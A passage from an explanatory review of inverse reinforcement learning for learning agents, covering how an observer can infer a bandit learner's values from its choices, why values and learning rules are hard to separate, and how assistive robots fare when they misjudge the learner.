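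The observer then counts how often the learner has chosen each option and runs the Boltzmann formula backwards. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of past rounds in which the learner chose option *a*, *K* is the number of options and *S* is the sum of all their rewards, which the observer fixes by convention, the estimate is

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + \frac{S}{K}$$

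This is the same calculation that misled the Boltzmann observer in the canteen, and after twenty lunches it would mislead this one too.

The woman in the original example later stopped ordering dumplings altogether, so the estimated gap kept growing. A Boltzmann learner with her tastes and β at 1 would instead keep ordering dumplings about one day in eight and soup about one day in 170, however well she knew the menu. As the record grows, her early confusion makes up less of it, the shares settle at these levels, and the formula returns the true gaps.

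She loses about 0.27 points a day through these permanent lapses. Her total regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of lunches, so she is not a no-regret learner. The observer can measure the gaps because her continued lapses reveal them.

The theorem limits the error in each option's estimated reward to the sum of two terms. The first reflects chance variation in the counts and shrinks with the square root of the record's length. The second is the average error in the learner's own estimates so far. Both terms grow in proportion as the learner's rarest option becomes rarer. The guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every option at least once.

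Rarely chosen options make the guarantee very weak in practice. Suppose the woman has known her tastes from the start, so the second term is zero. After 10,000 lunches, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimates are within about 18 points, on a ten-point scale. Guaranteeing that they are within 1 point would take about 4.6 million lunches. The actual error after 10,000 lunches would be far smaller. She would have ordered soup about 59 times, give or take 8, so the estimate for soup would be off by roughly a tenth of a point.

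For Boltzmann learners, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can match the choice probabilities that follow from the true rewards with a total error that grows only as √*T*, both for a single repeated choice and for a learner that moves between situations. They show that this would imply a guarantee for finding the best option, which they also list as open. A weaker guarantee already follows from the theorem above, because if every estimate is within some distance of the truth, taking the option with the highest estimate loses at most twice that distance. Unlike this guarantee, the conjectured bounds would not get worse when an option is rare.

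This inference depends heavily on the assumption about β. If the learner became more consistent with experience, as people who know a menu well tend to, the observer would again mistake consistency for large gaps.

### Inferring beliefs from choice probabilities

Petriconi and colleagues also leave the learning rule partly open, but they try to recover only the gaps the learner believes in at each moment. The formula described earlier, which turns choice probabilities into believed gaps, is exact for a learner whose probabilities follow one particular curve *v*. The paper also covers learners that only come close to this reference learner.

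For these other learners, error also arises if, after the same history of choices and rewards, the real learner chooses with different probabilities from the reference learner or holds different beliefs about the gaps. A learner that uses Thompson sampling with the same Gaussian prior updates its beliefs exactly as the reference does, so only a difference in choice probabilities can add this additional error.

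The choice of curve can matter a good deal. In the earlier example of a learner that chose its favourite arm 70% of the time, the normal curve gave a believed gap of 0.157. Petriconi and colleagues also use a second curve,

$$\Psi(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\left(\sqrt{x^2+4}-x\right)^2\right)$$

which comes from another approximation to Thompson sampling. Applied to the same probabilities, it gives a gap of 0.215, which is 37% larger. An observer who knows that the learner does something like Thompson sampling can therefore get the believed gap roughly right, but not precisely.

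They tested this on simulated learners by applying the second curve to Thompson sampling and two other randomised rules, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. The observer received the exact choice probabilities, so any error came from the mismatch between rules. The errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling, both with two arms and with four. The results include only runs in which the learner's probabilities stayed within 0.2 of the reference learner's, because the theorem requires this. In one test with eight arms and the normal curve, only three of the Maillard runs met this condition. The simulations therefore support the method for learners near the reference but provide little evidence about others.

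The number of usable rounds also limits what can be inferred. In these tests, a round counted only if the learner chose an arm other than its overall favourite while giving both arms at least a 40% chance. With eight arms, the learner kept exploring throughout the 2,000 rounds but spread its choices over so many arms that almost no rounds counted. With fewer arms, usable rounds became scarce once the learner settled.

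The paper's main error measure averages over all rounds and counts unusable ones as zero, so it falls as the learner settles even if the estimates don't improve. Petriconi and colleagues warn against treating the small values for eight arms as an improvement.

A real record usually contains one choice per round, not batches of choices made with fixed probabilities. Each probability can instead be estimated from the previous 20, 50 or 100 choices, but without a guarantee, because the learner's probabilities may change within that window. When this was tried, the estimates generally became more accurate as the learner settled, which is also when the probabilities reveal least about the gaps in value between options.

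The observer must also know how uncertain the learner was at the start. When the researchers gave the observer a prior variance for one arm that was wrong by a factor of two or four, the errors were largest in the early rounds, which this method depends on, and then generally declined as rewards outweighed the prior. The errors were worst when that arm was the best one, because every comparison uses the best arm.

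### Discarding the early choices

Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, treat the learner's early rounds as contamination. Their observer discards these rounds, called the burn-in, and looks for the preferences that best explain the rest. The observer doesn't need a model of how the learner explores.

The setting is a contextual bandit like the one in the transplant study, where an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The observer looks for weights that maximize how often the learner took the highest-scoring option.

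The key assumption is that, after the burn-in, the learner's probability of error on any given set of options is at most η, where η < 1/2. The learner then chooses the best option with probability at least 1 − η and any other option with probability at most η. An observer that names the wrong option as best will therefore disagree with the learner more often than one that names the right option, by at least 1 − 2η. The observer can thus move towards the truth by agreeing with the learner as often as possible, even though some of the learner's choices are mistakes.

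With *N* rounds in total and a burn-in of *T*, the reward that someone would lose per round by following the observer's weights is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta(T)}\sqrt{\frac{d \log K \,\log (N-T)}{N-T}}$$

where *d* is the number of features and *K* the number of options. A longer burn-in lowers η but leaves less data. If discarding half the record cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%, the first factor falls from 5 to 1.25, while the second rises by only about 40%, so the observer gains. If the error rate was 10% to begin with, even a perfect second half wouldn't justify the loss.

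Kong and colleagues conclude that the observer's loss shrinks at about the same rate as the average regret of a standard learner, roughly 1/√*N*, even though the observer never sees a reward. For this result, the burn-in can be *N* raised to any fixed power below 1, so the discarded share of the record shrinks as the record grows. The proof assumes that the best option always beats the second best by some minimum amount. The method still worked in their simulations, where this condition doesn't strictly hold because the features are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and near-ties can occur.

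In those simulations, learners that used linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling chose among up to 200 options with up to 50 features over 10,000 rounds. As the burn-in grew, the observer's error fell and then rose. With no burn-in, the observer's estimate of the weights was consistently worse than the learner's own. With the best burn-in it was about as good, but finding that burn-in required knowing the true weights. A real observer could use a fixed rule and discard the first $N^{0.9}$ of $N$ rounds, or about 4,000 of 10,000. This rule did badly on short records, because it left too little data, but came close to the accuracy of the best burn-in on long ones.

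An observer can't check the central assumption on a real record because they don't know which options were best. Kong and colleagues suggest checking whether the learner's choices become more predictable over time. In 20 simulated runs, a model fitted within each stretch of the record predicted choices about 10 percentage points more accurately in the last 30% than in the first 30%. An observer can use this check to detect a learner that is still exploring, but not to confirm that the learner has settled on the best option, because the greedy Bayesian that never tries the better arm is perfectly predictable.

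### Are early choices signal or noise?

Petriconi and colleagues learn about gaps only while the learner is undecided, whereas Kong and colleagues want to wait until it has decided. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from a difference in whether the options change.

In a canteen that serves the same three dishes every day, an observer who discarded the woman's choices before day 15 would learn only that curry is her favourite, because she orders nothing else from then on. If the menu changed daily, the observer could learn much more from her later choices. On one day she might choose a mild, cheap curry over a hot, expensive one, and on another a hot curry over a mild soup. Each choice compares a different mixture of spice, price and type of dish, so many such choices limit how much weight she can be giving to each feature, even if she never makes a mistake. The changing menu produces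 the close comparisons that would otherwise have to come from her exploration.

The methods also serve different goals. Kong and colleagues say that many sets of weights can explain the same choices, so they aim for a policy that makes good choices and don't promise to recover the exact values. A good policy is enough for an assistant that will face similar menus. But the assistant can't use it to work out what the woman believed on day 14, which is the kind of question Petriconi and colleagues' method addresses.

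Early choices can also help when the options change, if the observer models how the learner improves. In *IBCB*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) use the whole history of a learner that updates its policy in batches. They turn the problem into a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. They report that this beat several imitation methods on synthetic and real data, and that it worked well on the records of novices. Discarding the early rounds therefore suits an observer who has a long record and no trusted model of learning. With a short record, little may be left after the burn-in.

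### Recommending to someone who is still learning

Unlike these observers, which only watch, a recommender system can also decide what the learner chooses from. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study how quickly such a system can find a user's best option when she is still learning her own tastes and the system sees only whether she accepts each recommendation.

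The user keeps a confidence interval for each type of item, centred on its average reward so far. She rejects a recommended item only if the interval for some other item lies entirely above its own. The system knows this general form but not the width of the intervals, which depends on how willing she is to explore. Her confidence may also change over time.

A rejection is much more informative than an acceptance. In the narrowest standard setting, the intervals match those of UCB1. If the user has accepted 100 recommendations in this setting, including 50 of curry and 10 of soup, her interval for curry extends 0.43 either side of its average, and her interval for soup extends 0.96. She will reject soup because of curry only if curry's average is at least 1.39 higher. If she accepts the soup, it may be slightly worse than the curry or much better. Whatever the width of her intervals, a rejection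 means that some other item has done better on average.

She may still reject the best item early on because of a few bad experiences with it. Yao and colleagues therefore design a system that works in two phases. In the first, the system cycles through the items, recommending each one until she rejects it, and treats none of these rejections as final. This phase ends once she has accepted enough recommendations overall for her intervals to be reliable. In the second, the system keeps recommending the item she has accepted least often and permanently drops any item she rejects, until one is left.

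With three items and UCB1's intervals, the first phase needs 120 acceptances for the second to find the best item with 95% probability, 600 for 99%, and 6,000 for 99.9%. The chance that the user's experience has misled her falls only in inverse proportion to the number of recommendations she has accepted, and the system's inference can't be more reliable than her experience. Yao and colleagues prove that no system can improve on this rate. If the system could see her rewards, going from 95% to 99.9% would multiply the number of recommendations by only about 2.3, compared with 50 here.

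A more adventurous user shortens the first phase. Doubling the parameter that controls her exploration widens her intervals by about 40% and reduces the 120 acceptances to about 11. The second phase then takes longer, because she keeps accepting inferior items until she has much more evidence against them. The system can't control this parameter, but it needs a rough estimate of it to determine when the first phase can end.

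*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, a follow-up from 2022, makes the user's rule more general. The system offers two items at a time, and the user compares them by estimated value plus an exploration bonus. She may form her estimates by any method whose errors shrink at a suitable rate as she gains experience with similar items. One parameter describes how fast she learns, and another describes how strongly she explores. LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for options that share features, is a special case. The model also covers an ordinary user whose estimates improve much more slowly.

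## Whether values and the learning rule can be inferred together

An observer who knows nothing in advance about how a learner explores has to infer both the learning rule and the learner's values from the same choices. This means estimating the size of the exploration bonus along with the gaps in reward between arms for a UCB learner, and the prior along with the rewards for a Bayesian one. In both families, some changes to the learning rule exactly cancel some changes to the values, so different combinations of the two produce the same choices, and the observer cannot distinguish them however many choices are recorded.

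### The missing unit

Suppose a UCB learner takes the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + w\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where the weight *w* is 1 for UCB1. A second learner gets exactly twice as much reward from every pull and has twice the weight. All its scores are double the first learner's, so the same arm comes out on top in every round and the two learners leave identical records. This works for any positive factor *c*, because

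$$c\bar{x}_i + cw\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}} = c\left(\bar{x}_i + w\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}\right)$$

An observer who assumes half the true bonus therefore infers gaps half their true size, as in the earlier example, and this explanation fits the choices just as well as the true one. The choices determine only each gap divided by *w*, so the scale of the gaps remains unknown.

The unit has to come from other information. An observer who knows that every reward is 0 or 1 can rule out the second learner, whose rewards would be 0 or 2. Knowing how much rewards vary from pull to pull also helps. A learner with a small bonus is more likely to stop pulling a good arm after a run of bad luck, so erratic choices are evidence that the bonus is small compared with this variation.

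For a Bayesian learner with Gaussian beliefs, four things have to change together: the rewards, the prior mean, the prior spread and the noise. The woman in the canteen expected any dish to be worth 5 points, give or take 2, and plates of the same dish varied by 2. Imagine another diner who expects 10, give or take 4, whose plates vary by 4 and who enjoys every plate exactly twice as much. The weight of the prior is the same for both, since

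$$\delta^2 = \frac{(c\sigma_s)^2}{(c\sigma_0)^2} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

The posterior means and standard deviations therefore double, and so do the UCL scores. The two diners order the same lunches if they choose greedily or by UCL, and they order each lunch with the same probability if they use Thompson sampling. With softmax, their probabilities match only if the second diner's β is half the first's.

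Adding the same number to every reward and to the prior mean doesn't change the agent's choices either. If an observer knows only that the woman's prior counts as much as one plate, her second order of dumplings therefore shows that the first plate exceeded her expectations by at least 0.82 prior standard deviations, but the observer can't tell how many points it was worth.

### High hopes or an exploration bonus

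A learner may go back to an arm it has rarely tried because its choice rule includes a bonus, or because it started out with high hopes for every arm. Suppose a greedy Bayesian's prior counts as two imaginary pulls that each paid 1, and an arm has paid 0.5 on average over *n* real pulls. The prior then raises the estimate above 0.5 by

$$\frac{2 \times (1 - 0.5)}{2 + n} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Compare this with a bonus that shrinks with the square root of *n* and has the same size after two pulls:

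| Pulls of the arm | Added by the optimistic prior | Added by the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.036 |

After eight pulls, the bonus and the prior's contribution differ by only 0.025. If rewards are 0 or 1, luck typically moves an average of eight rewards by about 0.18, so a short record hardly distinguishes the two explanations. After 98 pulls, the bonus is three and a half times the prior's contribution.

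The observer sees neither number, only when the learner gives up on an arm. Once the learner knows its favourite well, it drops another arm when the prior or the bonus no longer makes up for the gap. The number of pulls this takes is inversely proportional to the gap for the optimist, and to the square of the gap for a learner that uses the bonus. Suppose a learner drops one arm after 8 pulls and another after 98. Luck aside, the first arm's gap is about 12 times the second's if the learner is an optimist, but only 3.5 times if it uses the bonus. An observer who picks the wrong family therefore gets the ratios between gaps wrong, but an error in *w* alone doesn't affect them.

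A long record can distinguish the families because UCB's bonus also grows with the logarithm of *t*. This logarithm doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, so a UCB learner should roughly double its total pulls of each inferior arm over that period. A greedy optimist returns to an arm it has dropped only if its favourite starts to give disappointing rewards. A record of twenty lunches is far too short to show this difference.

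Different optimistic priors are also hard to tell apart, and here a longer record doesn't help much. A prior that counts as one imaginary pull paying 1.5 adds 1/(*n* + 1) to the same arm's estimate. After two pulls the addition is 0.33 instead of 0.25, but after 98 pulls it is 0.0101 instead of 0.0100. Only the earliest choices can distinguish a very optimistic prior held weakly from a moderately optimistic one held more firmly.

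An observer who knows that someone is an optimist can learn more about what that person values than if the person were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the two rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the path. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

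### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

UCB and optimistic Bayesian learning are both sensible ways to look for good options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if the agent might instead be irrational in any way. They explain behaviour using a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour. They assume the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the argument also applies to learners.

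Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. For example, the woman may like soup best but have a planner that makes her order curry.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations that do very well on this measure. In the canteen, these would be:

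- The woman values nothing, and simply has a disposition to order as she does.
- At every moment she values ordering exactly what she then orders, and she does this perfectly.
- At every moment she hates what she then orders, and she always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Each absurd explanation needs only a program for her behaviour plus a few extra lines. No other explanation can be much shorter than that program, because any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can also be used to generate it. The absurd explanations are therefore always among the simplest. The program in the first one might even be the UCB rule with her true enjoyment of each dish written into it. That explanation would then differ from the true one only in that those numbers would not count as her values.

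Favoring simpler explanations can't rule out an exact reversal of her values either. Suppose a learner's enjoyment of each dish is the negative of her true enjoyment, and it picks the dish for which average enjoyment minus the bonus is lowest. It makes the same choices as an ordinary UCB learner, and its program needs little more than a few extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short to write. They only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by noting that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is already serious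 for an assistant that acts on its inferences.

Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. The first absurd explanation has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two have very simple planners.

If every reward function remains possible, an assistant can't protect itself from large losses. Suppose one dish is worth 1 and another −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always orders the same dish, it may lose 2 points every day compared with ordering the better one. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point a day on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. This is a much bigger problem than the missing unit, because doubling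 every reward doesn't change which dish to order.

### Adding information from outside the choices

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. UCB and Bayesian models include one such assumption, that the learner is looking for options it will value highly. This rules out the possibility that the woman hates everything she orders, but it doesn't supply the missing unit or show whether she has high hopes or an exploration bonus.

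Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, propose that researchers state openly which parts of an agent they are fixing as a standard and which they are inferring. Ordinary IRL fixes everything except the reward function. But researchers can also fix the reward function and infer the agent's biases, for instance by specifying what a doctor ought to care about and asking how optimistic the doctor seems. In their example, the agent starts with neutral probabilities $P_0$ for how the world might work and then distorts them:

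$$P(\text{world}) \propto P_0(\text{world})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{value}(\text{world})}{\beta}\right)$$

Here the value of a world is how well the agent expects to do in it, and β measures how neutral the agent is, whereas in the Boltzmann formula it measures how consistent the agent's choices are. Suppose two equally likely worlds have values of 1 and 0. If β is 1, the agent gives the better world a probability of 73%. If β is −1, the agent is a pessimist and the probability is 27%. If β is very large, the probability stays near 50%. Doubling both β and all the values leaves the beliefs unchanged, so the unit of value is undetermined here too. Fixing the values makes it possible to estimate the agent's optimism.

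Jarrett and colleagues call what they infer an "as-if" interpretation, meaning that the doctor behaves as if optimistic, whatever the doctor actually thinks. Someone who wants to know the woman's tastes can't assume them in advance, so they have to assume something about how she learns. The framework makes this choice explicit but can't determine which choice is correct.

A researcher could learn how she explores from a task where the rewards are known, such as a game with slot machines that pay cash, and then use the result to interpret her lunch choices. This works only if she explores dishes the same way she explores slot machines. The game would also measure her exploration bonus in money, and the researcher would have to convert that into enjoyment of lunch.

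Cao and colleagues showed that when the observer knows the choice rule, seeing the same agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its rewards. Watching her in several canteens helps less when the observer must also infer the rule. Her choices fit equally well in every canteen if her rewards and her bonus are both twice as large as the observer thinks, or if her values are reversed and she always seeks the worst. Different canteens are more useful for separating high expectations from a bonus, because an experimenter can pick options for which the two predict different choices.

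The observer could also ask her. If she says that curry is two points better than dumplings and the observer believes her, her answer supplies the missing unit. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that self-reports can solve the larger problem of separating values from irrationality. They cite evidence that how people assess their own values depends on the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. This objection seems stronger against asking someone how rational she is than against asking how much she likes a dish.

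Finally, the observer could look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could see from her code whether she based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or when she expected to lose. An observer could likewise read a bandit algorithm's bonus from its code, if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, but nobody can yet do the same with a diner's brain.

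### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn an agent's planner from its behaviour, given some extra assumptions. Their simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six basic types were an optimal agent, two that discounted hyperbolically like the agents Evans and colleagues studied, one that planned only a few steps ahead, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version.

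The observer trained a neural network as a model of the planner, which predicted the agent's moves from a map and a set of rewards. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until the network's moves matched the agent's. One version of the observer trained its network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. It started with a network that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, a third version did the same without starting from a network that imitated an optimal agent.

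To score each observer, Shah and colleagues calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each observer predicted the agent's moves after the walls in the grid had changed:

| Observer | Reward, average over 12 agents | Reward, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
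| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, with a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last observer predicted the agent's moves best but learned almost nothing about its values. This shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe occurring in a working system. A researcher who wants to know what a learner values therefore can't choose between models of the learner by predictive accuracy alone.

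All these observers used a neural network, which only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%. They conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than its flexibility helps. Their detailed results suggest that this depends on whether the agent is noisy. Although five of the six agents without noise were biased, the exact planner averaged 96% on these six, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. On the six noisy agents, the exact planner averaged 48%, compared with 92% for the network.

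These agents had fixed biases and were not learning, and the method relies on observing the same planner in thousands of tasks. To learn a diner's exploration rule this way, the observer would need to see how she behaved in a great many new canteens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which limits what the observer can carry over from one kind to another.

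### Which mistakes are harmless

An observer who can't find the correct rule would at least like to know which mistakes about it matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. Let *f* be the observer's model, which assigns to every reward function the behaviour that it would produce, and let *g* be the way the agent really behaves. The observer sees $g(R)$ and looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under *f*. In the longer treatment by Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the model *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

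1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. Any behaviour that *g* can produce, *f* can also produce.
3. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
4. *f* and *g* are different.

The first condition is the important one because it guarantees that the observer reaches an acceptable answer despite using the wrong model. A strict UCB model of a person already has trouble with the second, because a single choice that breaks the UCB rule makes the whole record impossible under the model.

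Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate consider two standards, which are that the functions have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. In a bandit, a policy is a way of dividing choices among the arms, so the first standard requires the observer to identify the best arm, and the second requires it to infer all the gaps between the arms' values up to a common factor.

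Skalse and Abate find that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. It meets the weaker standard for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong model of where actions lead, except in special cases.

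These standard models describe agents with a fixed policy, so the theorems about them don't apply directly to learners like the woman, who ordered dumplings most often over her first twenty lunches even though they were not the best dish. But the definition also covers learners, because *f* can assign any kind of data to a reward function, including the probabilities of whole sequences of choices.

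Skalse and Abate also prove that if *f* meets the third condition, it is robust to exactly those other models *g* that amount to making a harmless change to the rewards and then applying *f*. A UCB learner with *w* = 2 makes the same choices as one with *w* = 1 and rewards half as large. Halving every reward is harmless by both standards. An observer that is wrong only about *w* will therefore still rank policies correctly, provided that it could do so with the right *w* and doesn't assume a particular amount of noise in the rewards.

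Confusing an optimistic prior with a bonus can be harmful in this sense, because it can change which option the observer recommends. Suppose the learner that dropped one arm after 8 pulls and another after 98 must choose between the second arm and a gamble that gives the best arm 80% of the time and the first arm 20% of the time. If the first arm's gap is 12 times the second's, the gamble loses 2.4 times as much as taking the second arm for certain. If the ratio is 3.5, the gamble loses 0.7 times as much, so the observer would recommend the gamble.

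*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, not just whether the two are equivalent. For a very wide class of models, even an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy, the discount factor or the environment's dynamics removes any guarantee of an accurate inference. Under the Boltzmann formula, for example, if someone takes one dish 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. This mistake hardly matters if β is 1, because the dishes are then almost equally good, but if β is 0.001, the same percentages correspond to a gap of 4 points.

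These results are about guarantees that must hold for every possible reward function, with unlimited data. An observer whose model is slightly wrong may still do well with most learners, but simulations are needed to test how well it does in practice.

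## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong learner

Chan and colleagues tested wrong assumptions with a robot that acts on what it infers, so its mistakes reduce the learner's reward. In each round, the learner asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or a different one. She then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave, but the robot never sees the reward. In the canteen, the robot would be a program that receives the woman's order every morning and may request a different dish.

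They call this the assistive multi-armed bandit. The robot can always match the person's performance by pulling the arm she asks for. To do better, it has to infer from her requests which arms have given her good rewards, correct her mistakes, and perhaps make her try an arm she would have neglected.

### Copying the most frequent request

Someone who already knows her tastes is easy to assist. Suppose her requests vary only through random lapses and she asks for the best arm more often than for any other. A robot that pulls whichever arm she has requested most often will soon be right nearly every time. Its total expected regret, over any number of rounds, is at most

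$$\sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

where the sum covers the inferior arms, $\Delta_i$ is an arm's gap, $f_i$ is the share of her requests that go to it, and $f_*$ is the share that go to the best arm. If the woman asks for curry 70% of the time, dumplings 20% and soup 10%, the program loses at most about 32 points in total, even if it orders her lunch for the rest of her life. Someone who has to find the best arm from its rewards can't do this well. On some bandits, her regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

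The same robot can fail forever if the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner with two arms, one of which has a known value. Suppose the known arm is worth 0.5 and the other gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The learner asks for the uncertain arm first, and one time in ten it gives 0. Its average is now 0, so she asks for the known arm. If the robot settles ties in favour of her latest request, it pulls the known arm too. She learns nothing new from this, so she asks for the known arm in every later round. The pair then lose an average of 0.4 per round. Because this happens at least one time in ten, their long-run expected regret is at least 0.04 per round.

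A greedy learner acting alone would also have got stuck, but a better robot could have rescued her. It would occasionally pull each arm regardless of her requests, doing so less and less often but never stopping. The rest of the time, it would pull the arm she had requested most often. Her averages would then approach the true values, she would come to request the best arm most often, and the regret per round would shrink to zero. This works for any learner who most often requests the arm with the best average so far. The robot needs no further details of how she learns, but it must know that she is learning, because a robot that assumes she already knows the arms' values has no reason to make her try them.

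The robots that Chan and colleagues trained in simulation showed the same difference. In one variant of the task, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. A robot trained for a learner first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. A robot trained for an expert skipped the first stage.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

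A learner who follows the simple rule win-stay-lose-shift repeats an arm if it pays 1 and switches to another at random if it pays 0. She never settles on one arm, because even the best arm sometimes pays 0. With two arms that pay 90% and 50% of the time, she chooses the worse one in a sixth of rounds in the long run, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

For the robot, however, she is an ideal person to assist. The robot knows which arm it has just pulled. If she asks for the same arm again, the reward was 1, and if she asks for a different one, it was 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and run the best available bandit algorithm itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can achieve the lowest possible regret on a bandit with rewards of 1 or 0. In their simulations, assistance cut this learner's regret over 50 rounds from about 7 to 3.5, compared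 with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner.

A person could be just as helpful without trying to choose well at all, by asking for one fixed arm after every success and another after every failure. What the robot needs is information. If it is to pull the best of *N* arms with probability at least $1 - f$, the requests it has seen must carry at least

$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 90% success rate, that is 0.8 bits. A person who chooses well but reveals little about her experience may leave the robot short of this.

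The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the robot's power to override requests. In the variants where the person's choices always took effect, the strategy was less attractive because she bore the consequences of every poor choice.

### What five choices reveal

The simulated bandit had four arms that paid 1 or 0. Each arm's success rate was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, Chan and colleagues simulated four kinds of learner:

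- an epsilon-greedy learner, who takes the arm with the best average so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise
- a Thompson sampler
- a UCL learner, who adds softmax noise to the upper credible limits
- a Gittins planner

They also simulated a noisy expert, which knows each arm's success rate and chooses the best arm 90% of the time and a random arm the other 10%.

In the first experiment, an observer watched a learner make five choices, without assisting her. The observer then calculated how plausible each combination of success rates was, using either the right model of the learner or the assumption that she was a noisy expert. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer finally assigned to the true success rates. The observer's starting beliefs score 0, so a negative score means watching made the estimate worse.

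| Actual learner | Right model | Observer assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins planner | 0.94 | 0.20 |

In discussing these results, Chan and colleagues name only epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling as cases where the expert assumption does worse than having no data, but UCL is lowest of all in their figures.

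If these are natural logarithms and the observer has the right model, five choices by a Gittins planner typically raise the density at the truth to about 2.6 times its starting value. Five choices by a Thompson sampler or a UCL learner raise it by only 2% or 3%, so the observer learns almost nothing from so few choices. For these two learners, the right model mainly keeps the observer from drawing conclusions that the choices don't support. An observer who uses the expert model does draw such conclusions, and the density at the truth falls by about a fifth for the Thompson sampler and a quarter for UCL.

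Five rounds are barely enough to try each of the four arms once, so these figures are weak evidence about longer records. The only wrong model tested is the expert, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when an observer mistakes a UCL learner for a Thompson sampler.

### Assisting someone who learns differently

Chan and colleagues did compare wrong learning models in their assistance experiment. They trained a separate robot, a small neural network, for each kind of person, using simulated 50-round games in which the training program could see the rewards. They then paired every robot with every kind of person. Each figure is the change in the person's reward over 50 rounds compared with having no robot.

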